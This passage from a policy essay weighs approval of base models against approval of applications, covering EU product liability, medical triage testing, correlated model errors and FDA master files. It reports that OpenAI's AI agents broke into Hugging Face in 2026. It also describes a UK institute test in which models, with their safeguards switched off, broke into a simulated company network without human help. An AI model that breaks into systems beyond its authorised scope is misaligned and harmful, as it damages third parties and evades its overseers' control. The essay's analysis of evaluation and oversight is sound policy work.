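| 10 | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| 100 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| 1,000 | €10,000 | €200,000 | €210,000 |

Approving only applications would cost €300,000 per product in every row, so the central approval pays for itself once 100 products use it. The break-even number is the cost of the central approval divided by the amount it saves each application. If it saved only €20,000 per application, 500 products would have to use it. The saving might be small for the triage assistant, which would still need its clinical study.

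The saving comes only from products that need their own approval. A company that sells newsletter software would have paid nothing under a rule that covered only applications, but it might now pay more for access to the model. The public may benefit from a check on the model's dangerous abilities, but the newsletter company's customers would help pay for it.

The same arithmetic supports part of the opponents' argument about competition. A developer with 1,000 business customers could recover €10 million by charging each €10,000, but a new developer with 20 customers would need €500,000 from each. A university that gives its model away has no customers to charge. And if models last only 10 to 15 months, a developer has little time to recover the cost before it needs another approval.

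Some supporters of strict rules share this worry. The AI Now Institute asked whether a licensing scheme like the one Microsoft had lobbied for would increase scrutiny or simply favour established companies. Lower fees for small developers would help, but the tests would still cost money. An exemption for less powerful models would help more, and most proposals for frontier licensing already include one. For application builders, a central approval could reduce the advantage of large companies, because small ones could use evidence they could not afford to produce themselves.

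### Who pays when a model and a product both contribute to harm

Some critics would rely on liability instead, letting companies sell what they like and making them pay for the harm they cause. Companies would not have to wait for approval, and nobody would have to predict every danger. Liability also covers products that no regulator reviews.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Its maker cannot avoid liability by listing every possible fault, so a warning on the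 nurse's screen would not excuse the maker of a dangerous triage assistant.

Suppose an EU hospital uses the assistant, and its base model tends to classify women's descriptions of chest pain as anxiety. A woman having a heart attack waits for hours and suffers permanent damage. The triage company is liable for defects in the finished product, including those in components it chose to build in. The base-model developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other under national law.

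The outcome changes if the model returns no urgency level and the triage company's software treats the blank as "not urgent". A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. The model's developer would have a good chance of proving that here, which would leave the triage company to pay.

Contracts may affect how the developer and the builder finally divide the cost, but they cannot reduce what the patient receives. The directive expressly bars a product maker from recovering money from a small software supplier if the maker has agreed to waive that right. A major base-model developer is too large to benefit from that provision. The directive leaves recovery from larger suppliers to national law, so a powerful developer may still try to write terms that put most of the cost on the builder.

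A patient would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. The directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and requires the court to presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works to get this help.

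Developers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. Base models often surprise their makers, so courts may hear this argument often. It is weaker for a model that the developer still controls, because the relevant knowledge then includes whatever scientists learn while the developer has control.

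Component liability also gives the developer a reason to keep working on safety even if only the builder needs approval. In the game that Laufer and colleagues describe, a developer that contributes nothing to safety loses nothing when the product injures someone, but under the directive it might have to compensate the victim.

### Harm that liability does not reach

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. The European Union excluded purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, although other laws may cover them. A tenant rejected by biased software therefore gets nothing under it, and neither does a customer whose AI agent makes a bad payment. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

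Free open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If the triage company built its assistant on such a model, the patient could claim from the triage company but not from the developer. A small company might be unable to pay. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims in that position, but does not require them to.

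A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and wanted the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

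The dispute about testing stems from an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who should be held responsible for harm that happens before a product goes on sale. The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals, and a developer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

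Liability works best as a deterrent when victims can identify the cause of their injury and the company can afford to compensate them. Neither may be true in a catastrophe. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of liability would be too weak for the size of the danger. To act on such risks beforehand, a government has to use something other than liability.

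Governments can also combine approval with liability, as they already do for medicines. Under the EU directive, a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, so an injured patient could use a breach of the approval requirements to help win a case. Approval would not by itself protect the triage company from having to pay damages.

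## What can be tested before the use is known

The arguments for approving base models and for approving applications depend on different beliefs about testing. A central AI body has to judge a model before anyone knows what companies will build on it, while a sector regulator can wait for a finished product. The usefulness of the earlier test depends on the risk, so the table sorts risks by the stage at which a tester could detect them.

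| Where testers can detect the risk | Example | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| In the model alone | It can break into company networks | The model and a realistic target |
| Only in a product and its setting | The triage assistant sends heart attack patients to the waiting room | The finished assistant, the nurses who use it and records of what happened to the patients |
| Only across products that share a model | Several hospitals' assistants miss the same patients | Results from several products on the same cases |

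### Dangers that show in the model alone

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The testers did not need to know what anyone would build on the models. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that they wanted to learn whether a model could find a way into a carefully designed network with no planted weaknesses.

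GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions the public can use, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier: the simulated company had automatic defences but no security staff to respond to an attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models still had no login details or internet access.

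The test therefore shows what the models can do, but not how often a member of the public could get them to do it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards and vets customers who want fewer restrictions. A central AI body would have to test those protections separately. The test without safeguards would matter most for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

No sector regulator would have run this test, because a product such as the triage assistant is not intended for attacking companies. A device regulator might test whether hackers could break into the assistant, but that would not show whether the model inside could help them break into other systems. The victims could work in any field and might never have bought a product built on the model. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*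 warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

A central body could also set a threshold for such an ability without knowing who the model's customers were. OpenAI already has one for its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", which includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at that level.

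Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the institute accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. Even the successful runs are "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this network required. If the developer has the burden of proof, no number of failed attacks can fully meet it. A regulator would probably have to settle for a fixed test, such as refusing approval to any model that breaks into a particular network within a set number of hours.

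Fixed tests can quickly become outdated. The institute spent five months building this network and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the two models solved it the first time they tried. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. A central body would have to keep making harder tests, or its approvals would soon mean little.

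### Emergencies hidden by a high score

A test of the model alone reveals much less about the triage assistant. Suppose that 3 per cent of patients arriving at an emergency department have a time-critical condition, such as a heart attack or a stroke, and that the assistant misses 30 per cent of them. Out of 10,000 patients, 300 would need immediate treatment, and the assistant would let 90 of them wait. If it classified everyone else correctly, its overall accuracy would still be 99.1 per cent, because those 90 people are only 0.9 per cent of all patients.

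The next table compares it with two alternatives. For simplicity, each product decides only whether a patient is an emergency, without using the five urgency levels.

| Product | Emergencies missed, out of 300 | Other patients wrongly marked as emergencies, out of 9,700 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage assistant | 90 | 0 | 99.1% |
| A more cautious assistant | 30 | 194 | 97.8% |
| Software that tells everyone to wait | 300 | 0 | 97.0% |

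The cautious assistant has a lower score but misses 60 fewer emergencies. Software that does nothing useful scores almost as well. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises existing tests of language models for marking answers only as right or wrong, which ignores the size of an error. In triage, this would count a missed stroke as no worse than seeing someone with a sprained ankle too soon.

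A regulator that knows the product's use can ask what share of emergencies it misses and work out how large a study has to be. Among 1,000 ordinary arrivals there would be about 30 emergencies. If the assistant missed nine of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 17 to 48 per cent. With 90 misses among 300 emergencies, the range narrows to 25 to 35 per cent. To get that many emergencies, the company would have to follow about 10,000 arrivals or collect the records of 300 past emergencies.

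A central body could run the base model on the same 300 records, if someone there had thought to test it for triage. But it would test the model without the builder's instructions and checks, and without a nurse who might describe the patient badly or overrule a correct answer.

### The same models with people using them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the user makes. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth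 group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

| Who used the model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; it received the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
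| Another language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A member of the public | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the group without one, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. GPT-4o did best when tested alone, choosing the right level of care 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 48.8 per cent for Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the group without one.

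Working alone, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversations with people they did so only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. People then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message omitted important facts. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

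The tests that a central body might use instead of trials with real people would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

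Simulated patients were only slightly more informative. When one scenario's score for level of care was 10 percentage points higher than another's with simulated patients, it was on average only 2 to 3 points higher with real people, and for two of the three models this relationship could have been due to chance. Scores for naming a relevant condition showed no relationship between simulated patients and real people. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

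The study is limited evidence about a triage assistant today. The researchers collected their data in 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but do not know whether people using them will also do better. The participants were also imagining symptoms, and they were not nurses, who know which facts matter.

Medical training does not guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped doctors only slightly with diagnosis. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the professionals did with its help.

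Other work also finds that test scores are a poor guide to performance in use. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that developers and researchers have mostly tested medical abilities with exam questions and simple written cases. They describe an experiment in which Hager and colleagues gave leading open-access models real patient cases. All the models were worse than clinicians at diagnosing patients, interpreting laboratory results and following treatment guidelines. This failure did not depend on how well members of the public could use a chatbot, so better conversation alone would not have fixed it.

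How testers connect to a model can affect its score. They usually send questions through a programming interface, and the resulting scores do not reliably carry over to the chatbot that people use (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). Standard tests also put each question in one fixed form, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out, whereas real users can ask for the same thing in many ways.

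Ong and colleagues think good tests may be easier to develop for a narrow clinical use than for a broad one. That favours testing the application, and it fits the FDA's idea of using benchmarks first and then evidence from clinical practice.

### Products that fail together

A regulator could judge ten triage assistants correctly, one at a time, and still not notice that they all fail on the same patients. Suppose one hospital sends a patient home by mistake, and he goes to a second hospital, whose assistant comes from a different company but uses the same base model. If each assistant misses 30 per cent of emergencies, both will miss the same emergency in 9 per cent of cases (0.30 × 0.30) if their errors are unrelated, but in 30 per cent if they always make the same errors. A separate clinical study of each product would find the same 30 per cent miss rate in either case.

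According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared method of scoring people can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations then make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every institution uses the same model, their errors are perfectly correlated, and having several decision-makers brings no benefit.

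*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the effect in forecasting. The researchers had copies of language models answer 50 yes-or-no questions, then calculated the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always go wrong together. The average correlation for copies of the same model was 0.68, with 0.59 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral.

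A standard formula converts the correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent forecasters that *n* copies are worth:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.68, the result is about 1.4, so adding nine more copies of the same model provides less new information than adding one independent forecaster.

If the errors of the two hospitals' assistants have the same correlation, *ρ*, and each assistant misses a share *p* of emergencies, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.30 and *ρ* at 0.68, this is 23 per cent. Out of 300 emergencies, both assistants would miss 70, compared with 27 if their errors were unrelated.

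This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from forecasting questions and from copies of the same model. Two companies' triage assistants would have different instructions and checks, which could make their errors less alike. Part of any correlation may also come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from a shared model. An unusual heart attack is hard for any product to recognise, so even assistants built on different models would tend to miss it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expected, and on which models and questions the comparison includes.

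It also notes that separately trained models often give very similar answers. Hospitals that bought assistants built on different developers' models might therefore get less protection than they expected. Still, *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about particular people. In those tasks, hospitals could use different models without losing accuracy, and if one assistant missed a patient's case, another would be more likely to catch it.

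To detect shared failure, a regulator would need to know which cases each product got wrong. Overall scores would not be enough, because two assistants that each catch 70 per cent of emergencies might miss the same people or different ones. The FDA could require every triage assistant to run on the same set of past cases, record the individual results, and check whether assistants that share a base model miss the same cases more often than those that do not. The FDA could not do the same for products used by banks or power companies. A central body could, but only if other regulators told it which model each product used and where it had failed.

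### How far one approval can replace the other

Testing the base model can save a device regulator some work when the result is bad. If a model often proposes the wrong urgency level even when it has all the facts, a company will struggle to build a safe triage assistant on it, and an early test could reveal this with little effort. A good result is much less useful, because people can still do badly with a model that does well alone. Requiring approval of the base model could therefore rule out some poor candidates for medical use, but could not replace a study of nurses using the finished assistant.

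Approving applications is an even weaker substitute for testing a model's dangerous abilities. Even if a device regulator found that the model could attack a network, refusing to approve the triage assistant would not stop an attacker from using the model some other way.

A larger version of Bean and colleagues' experiment could change the judgement about medical products. The original used only three models, too few to establish how well a model's test score predicts results in use. Researchers would take perhaps a dozen current base models and score each on tests that a central body could run before release. They would then build the same triage assistant on each model, have emergency nurses use it with actors playing patients, and count the emergencies each version missed. If the scores accurately predicted the misses, and a trial in several hospitals confirmed it, a device regulator could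 accept a model's test results in place of part of the clinical study.

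## What application builders and sector regulators can find out about the base model

A device regulator could accept a base model's test results in place of part of a clinical study only if it had the results. The developer holds them, and the company applying for approval usually does not. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily send it such information in confidence. The EU requires developers to give some of this information directly to the companies that build on their models.

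### What the builder does not know

The triage company often has to prove its assistant is safe without seeing the developer's test results, list of known failures or plans for updates. The developer keeps much of this information as trade secrets. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists limited visibility into other companies' models as a risk of generative devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency has the same difficulty because it learns about a device mostly from the company that makes it. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, noted that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices did not directly address third-party models or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from.

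Even one undisclosed fault can matter. Suppose the developer's staff know that the model tends to overlook facts near the end of long notes. The triage assistant misses 10 per cent of emergencies when the nurse's notes are short and 50 per cent when they are long, but only 2 per cent of emergencies have long notes. In a study of 300 emergencies, the company would expect about 32 misses, compared with 30 without the fault, and nobody would notice the difference. If the company knew about the fault, it could collect 100 emergencies with long notes, find about 50 misses rather than the 10 expected without the fault, and change its software to split long notes into parts.

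Developers can disclose only what they know. They train models on such large datasets that they may not know everything about them, as MedTech Dive reported after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. If the developer had never tested the model on long notes, it could not disclose how well the model handles them.

### The FDA's idea of a confidential file

The FDA asked in its discussion paper whether a "Foundation Model Device Master File" would help. A master file is confidential information that a supplier gives directly to the regulator for use in reviewing its customers' products. Shortly before the paper, in 2024, Innolitics consulted the FDA about a product built on a base model, and the agency suggested using its existing master file programme, according to the FDA's minutes.

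According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), either a base-model developer or a platform provider could submit a file to the FDA. The developer knows about the training, while a cloud host may know more about which version ran on a given day and what records exist. If a separate company hosts the model, the FDA might need a file from both.

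Hall Render lists what the FDA thinks a file could include. The right-hand column applies the list to the triage assistant.

| Possible contents | What an FDA reviewer might learn |
|---|---|
| Architecture and the origin of the training data | Whether the model may have seen the company's test cases in training |
| Supported uses, known limitations and ways of failing | Whether the model has trouble with long notes |
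| Results on healthcare benchmarks, including for different groups of patients | Whether the model already does worse on women's symptoms before anyone builds a product on it |
| Safeguards | Whether the model might refuse to discuss an overdose |
| Commitments about updates, and the availability of audit logs | Whether the company will hear about a new version, and whether anyone could reconstruct a dangerous answer |

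The FDA has not settled a procedure, but if it followed its existing practice with master files, the triage company's application would go like this:

1. The developer sends the file to the FDA, which stores it without approving or rejecting it.
2. The triage company asks the developer for permission to rely on the file. The developer gives it a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for this application.
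3. The company submits the letter with its own evidence about the assistant.
4. An FDA reviewer reads the file alongside the application. The company does not see the file unless the developer chooses to share it.
5. If the reviewer has questions about the model, the FDA puts them to the developer.
6. The FDA decides whether the company may sell the assistant.

The file would not authorise anything, so the developer could not advertise its model as cleared for medical use. It would help with reviewing, because ten companies could cite one file, and a reviewer who found a weakness while examining one product could look for it in the other nine companies' products.

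### The precedent in drugs and device components

Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a gel capsule in an interview with MedTech Dive. A capsule manufacturer may not want its customers to know the ingredients or how it makes the capsule, but the FDA needs both details to assess a drug inside the capsule, so the manufacturer sends them to the agency. Suppliers of materials and components for medical devices can do the same.

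The FDA has considered extending these files to models. Its Office of Generic Drugs looked at "model master files" that would let several drug companies rely on the same simulation, but had not resolved how to protect proprietary information, according to Citeline's *US FDA Developing Model Master File System To Grow Modeling, Simulation Field*. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) examines whether Type V, an existing category of drug master file, could hold information about AI models. The supplier would first have to send a letter of intent explaining what the file would contain and why the information could not go into an ordinary application. Some information about drug master files is public, so rivals might learn that a developer had filed.

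A base model is harder to document in a file than a gel capsule. The capsule manufacturer knows its ingredients, sells mainly to companies that need FDA approval, and can give a specification that every later batch has to meet. A base-model developer may not know why its model fails, most of its customers will never deal with the FDA, and it may replace a hosted model within months.

The drug procedure also relies on the supplier to fix any problem. When FDA reviewers find a deficiency in a drug master file, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug company only the general subject. This works for capsules, because the supplier can change the recipe. But a base-model developer with millions of users might not retrain its model to fix a problem that one triage company has with long patient notes. The triage company could solve the problem itself in a few days, but only if it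 were told the details.

### What the EU requires developers to tell builders

The EU AI Act makes disclosure between companies a legal duty. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

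- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of product it can go into
- its architecture, number of parameters, licence and acceptable-use policy
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means of building it into a product
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

The triage company would learn the maximum length of a note, but might not learn that the model overlooks facts in notes well below that limit. The annex does not specifically list test results or known failures. The company could argue that it needs them for a good understanding of the model's limitations, and the developer could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. The AI Office, which supervises base models for the European Commission, can ask the developer for more, including its evaluation results, and so can national authorities.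 Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk products, requiring the builder and its suppliers to sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. The triage company could use this agreement to ask for the developer's results on long notes, or for permission to run more tests than the normal terms allow. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a base model, though it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

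These agreements are not yet compulsory. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties on base-model developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2026.

In August 2026 the Commission also opened a channel for builders to complain to the AI Office if they think a developer has failed to meet its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. According to 高, the office can now demand documents, evaluate the model, order corrections, impose fines and require the developer to withdraw the model from the market.

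A builder can easily show that a developer has sent no documentation, but it would struggle to show that the documentation leaves out a known fault, because only the developer knows what it found. A small company may also hesitate to report a supplier whose model it cannot replace. A complaint does not entitle the builder to see what the AI Office discovers.

Even the EU's AI Office may depend on what developers volunteer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, urged the office to use its powers more actively.

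In Europe, many medical devices can be sold only after an accredited private body decides that they meet the requirements. The AI Act gives the AI Office and national authorities access to the developer's confidential documentation, but it does not give these private bodies that access. The body that can keep the triage assistant off the market may therefore know less about the model than authorities that become involved only later.

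### What each route would reveal about the triage assistant

| Route | What the triage company would learn | What an authority could learn | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Whatever the developer agrees to disclose | Whatever the company passes on | Anything the developer refuses to disclose |
| US master file | That a file exists, and whatever the FDA's questions imply | The confidential details that the developer chose to file | Faults that the developer left out or never found |
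| EU documentation (Article 53) | The model's design, input limits, intended tasks and kinds of training data | The developer's test results, on request | Whether long notes lead to missed emergencies |
| EU written agreement (Article 25(4)) | The information and access it needs to comply with the law | What the company puts in its own records | Details that the developer protects as trade secrets |
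| EU complaint | Documentation that the developer should have supplied, if the complaint succeeds | The developer's records and the results of the AI Office's own tests | Faults that neither the developer nor the office has looked for |

Under the American route, the regulator would learn more than the builder. The EU's documentation duty entitles the builder to some information, but only about the model in general.

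### Whether developers would file voluntarily

The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", a phrase Innolitics quotes from the discussion paper. It asked commenters what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a developer attract customers, because device makers would prefer a model that made their own review easier.

The strength of that incentive depends on how much the developer earns from medicine. Suppose a file costs $1 million a year to prepare and keep up to date, and device makers pay the developer $10 million a year for access to its model. If serving them costs almost nothing, the file pays for itself only if it increases that business by at least 10 per cent. A developer that specialises in medical models might expect such an increase, but one that earns billions elsewhere might give the work a low priority even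 if the file would make a small profit.

Filing also creates a legal risk for the developer, because a list of known failures is a written record that it knew about them, and an injured patient's lawyers might try to obtain it. A developer could reduce the risk by filing only favourable results and descriptions it has already published, but these would be of little use to a reviewer, who most needs the unfavourable results.

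The FDA could require more tests of a finished device if its base model had no file, or a file with no results for women. The builder would then have a reason to choose a better-documented model. But the builder would pay for the extra tests, and the developer would suffer only if enough customers left.

Comments to the FDA show that going beyond a voluntary scheme would be hard. CTA, a trade association for technology companies, had earlier asked the agency to avoid "overly restrictive requirements" for generative devices and to check first whether existing oversight already covered them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, had likewise called the FDA's existing powers sufficient. A voluntary file is compatible with both positions. According to Lenz, the discussion paper's ideas for review before sale appear to fit within existing processes. Requiring a file from a developer that sells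 no medical device would probably take a new law.

In its October 2026 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for evaluations that show where a device performs reliably, where it does not, what remains uncertain and what would reduce the danger. A builder that knows little about its base model can provide only part of this information. If the FDA tested specific tasks, as the Chamber prefers, a file describing the model's failures on long notes could change how the builder tests its product, but the model's average score on medical questions would add little.

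Getting developers to file is difficult, which is an argument for approving base models as well as applications. A central body that approved base models could pass the test results it obtained to the regulators of medicine, banking and energy. An FDA master file would not help a bank regulator, even if a bank used the same model.

### Bargaining power between the two companies

Without a law requiring the developer to share information, the builder has to get what it can by contract. Hall Render advises device companies to check their agreements for audit rights, notice of updates, help after incidents and a plan in case they lose the service. A large device manufacturer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a start-up that buys access through a cloud account will usually have to accept the standard ones.

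The provider groups in Vaidya's report consider a device's maker best equipped to evaluate it. The triage company is best equipped to evaluate its own screen and protocol, but the base-model developer is better equipped to explain the model. If the hospital can hold only the triage company responsible, that company bears the risk of faults it could not have discovered.

A master file could help small builders by letting them cite information they would never have persuaded the developer to give them. But they would still need a letter of authorisation from the developer. A developer could charge for the letter, reserve it for large customers or withhold it from a company that competes with its own medical product. The FDA could discourage this by asking every developer that submits a master file to authorise all its customers on the same terms.

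The EU's written agreements would strengthen the builder's position, since the developer could not refuse to discuss the matter. The two companies would still have to agree on what information is "necessary", and the one that needs the deal less would have the advantage.

### Keeping secrets from the public

Hospitals and patients would see none of what a master file contains. They already find it hard to learn which devices use base models. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD*, a survey of software sold as a medical device, explains that manufacturers often describe a new kind of model in familiar terms to help show that their product resembles an older one. An outsider may have to compare the FDA's public summary with research papers and other sources to find out what kind of model a device uses.

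The National Health Council, a patient group, has asked the FDA to make companies disclose the role of AI in a device, in language that both professionals and the public can understand. A device's label could name the base model and its version without revealing how the developer trained it. A hospital could then see whether two products it was considering depended on the same model and so might fail on the same patients.

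Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and a competitor could copy an expensive training method. These reasons hardly apply to the finding that a model overlooks facts in long notes. Publishing that finding might cost the developer some sales, but it would protect the patients of every company that uses the model.

### A file in two parts

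European drug regulators use a procedure that, if adapted to AI, would let application builders see more information about the base model. The manufacturer of an active ingredient can divide its master file into two parts. The drug company receives the part it needs to take responsibility for its medicine, and only the regulators see the restricted part, which contains the details of the manufacturing process.

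A base-model developer could divide its file in the same way. The restricted part would contain the architecture, the sources of the training data and how the safeguards work. The open part would go to every builder and list the known failures, the results for different patient groups and the conditions under which the developer had tested the model. The triage company would read about the long notes before designing its study, and the FDA could check whether the study dealt with them.

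The developer might still object that its list of failures was commercially valuable, since rivals could use it in their advertising. In that case, the developer could require builders to keep the open part confidential. The FDA would have to watch for developers moving embarrassing results into the restricted part, and it could do so because its reviewers would see both parts.

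## When a changed model or application needs new approval

A regulator approves a particular version of a product, and even a complete master file describes a model only as it was when the developer wrote the file. Afterwards, the triage company may reword its instructions, the hospital may use the assistant for different patients, and the developer may replace the model. Companies would delay fixes if every change required new approval, but if no change did, nurses could be relying on a product that no regulator had examined.

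### When someone else becomes responsible for a high-risk product

In EU law, the duties for a high-risk AI system fall on its provider, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The triage company is therefore the provider of its assistant from the start. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company or a hospital becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

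- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A hospital chain that sold the assistant to other hospitals under its own brand would do this, although a contract can leave the duties with the original provider.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that turned a general office chatbot into a triage tool would do this.

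The original provider then has no further duties as provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under amendments made in 2026, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that adapted a chatbot for triage could learn, for example, that the chatbot overlooks facts in long notes, which the general documentation might leave out. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which a chatbot's developer could do with a sentence in the terms of use.

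A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. The modified system then legally counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. According to the Commission guide that Schnurr cites in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

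In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably substantial, so the retailer becomes the provider. If the department only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist on the vendor's settings screen, it is less clear whether this change is substantial. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and Schnurr wants them to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

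A hospital that bought the triage assistant for use with adults and began using it for children would probably change the assistant's intended purpose and become its provider. It is less clear whether the triage company's own repairs would need new approval. If the company split long notes into parts so that the model missed fewer emergencies, the change would affect accuracy, which is one of the high-risk requirements. But the rule of thumb in older EU product law is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and this repair does neither.

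The company could avoid the question by describing the repair in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how much that assessment covers. A broader one requires more evidence before the first sale, but fewer later changes need a new assessment.

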